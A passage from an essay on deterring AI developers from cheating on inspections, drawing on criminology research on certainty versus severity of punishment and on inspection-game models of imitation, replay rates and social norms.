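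Researchers who study crime ask whether certainty or severity deters more. In *Deterrence*, a later chapter that refines his earlier conclusions, Nagin argues that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment that follows. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last, and reports that people's estimates of the risk often, but not always, affect how often they break rules. Durlauf and Nagin make the comparison precise by varying the probability and length of punishment while holding their product constant.

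Unlike a risk-neutral offender, a risk-seeking one would care about that mix of certainty and severity. If a violator keeps a gain of 1 even when caught, a 20 percent chance of a fine of 5 and a 10 percent chance of a fine of 10 both leave a risk-neutral party with 0 on average. For a risk-seeking party with r = −0.1, violating has a utility of 0.18 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. Risk-seeking would therefore explain why certainty deters more than severity, but so would not knowing the penalties or ignoring consequences that are years away.

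The laboratory evidence on severity is mixed. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015), the expected probability of punishment strongly influenced potential violators, but the size of the sanction did not. In the 2026 experiment with the charity donation, the sanction clearly reduced theft. Guessing that detection was likely had only a weak effect, which was marginally significant after the researchers accounted for differences between participants.

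Even among offenders, the effect ranges from none to seemingly very large, in Nagin's judgement, which the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* quotes. No single figure could therefore be applied to AI developers. Severity may also matter more to companies than to individual offenders, because companies may know more about the penalties. Someone who decides on the spot to break into a car is unlikely to work out the probable sentence, whereas a company's lawyers can look up the maximum fine and the appeals that reduced earlier ones.

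The advice that carries over most easily is to make inspection visible. According to the National Institute of Justice, police deter crime when they strengthen criminals' belief that they will be caught. An inspector can do the same by publishing how many segments it has replayed and how many planted forgeries it has found.

### Developers that copy success

Some parties may not estimate the odds and may instead copy whatever seems to work for others. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) models a large population of such parties. Pairs meet at random from time to time, and a party may switch to the other's behavior if the other has done better. The switch is more likely when the difference in payoff is larger.

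Let v be the share of parties that violate. In the notation used here, v changes at the rate

s × v(1 − v) × (G − p(G + L)),

where s measures how quickly parties update their behaviour. The product v(1 − v) is largest when the population is evenly split, because that is when a party most often meets someone who behaves differently. The last factor is the average value of a violation. Violations spread when it is positive and die out when it is negative, so imitation leads to the same deterrence threshold as calculation.

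If the inspector keeps adjusting its effort to the current number of violations, the population settles at a stable mixture of violators and compliers, much like the mixed equilibrium of the two-player game. If the inspector instead commits to a detection probability above the threshold, violations decline towards zero.

Cheating declines faster the further the inspector goes above the threshold. A calculating developer stops cheating as soon as violating is worth slightly less than complying, but imitators respond slowly to a small difference. Suppose half of all developers cheat at first and s is 1 per period. With 6 replays, violating is worth −0.14 on average, and the share of cheats takes about 15 periods to fall to 10 percent. With 12 replays, violating is worth −1.16, and the same fall takes about 2 periods. Such delays can also arise without imitation. In *Inspection games in a mean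 field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015), parties maximise their payoffs, but changing their behaviour quickly lowers those payoffs.

These results depend on the model's assumption that parties consider the size of the payoffs when they copy each other. If they copied whoever did better in the last round, regardless of the margin, a rare but heavy penalty would not deter violations. With 6 replays, a complier who met a violator would switch to violating 89 percent of the time, because the violator had escaped detection. A violator who met a complier would switch to complying only in the 11 percent of cases where the inspector had caught it. Violations would keep spreading, however large the penalty, unless the detection probability exceeded 50 percent, which takes 34 replays.

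Developers can copy only what they see, though. A successful forger has a strong reason to keep quiet, while an inspector can publicise each violation it catches, so developers may hear mostly about violators who were caught. Frontier AI is also developed by a few companies and states, not the large population that the model assumes, so a single rival's unexplained progress could influence all of them.

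Kolokoltsov and colleagues add social norms as a discomfort that violators feel most strongly when few others violate. Two societies with the same penalties can then settle at very different levels of crime because their histories differ. A government can gradually lower its fines with little visible effect until the norm breaks down and crime jumps. Restoring the old fines is then not enough to bring crime back down to its earlier level.

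The same thing could happen with replay rates. Suppose cheating causes developers a discomfort equivalent to a loss of 0.5 while fewer than a fifth of them cheat, and no discomfort once more than a fifth do. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the threshold is 5 percent while the norm holds and 10 percent after it has collapsed. Three replays are enough to deter cheating while the norm holds. If the inspector runs only two, cheating becomes worthwhile and spreads until the norm is gone. Going back to three would not reverse this, because the inspector would then need six.
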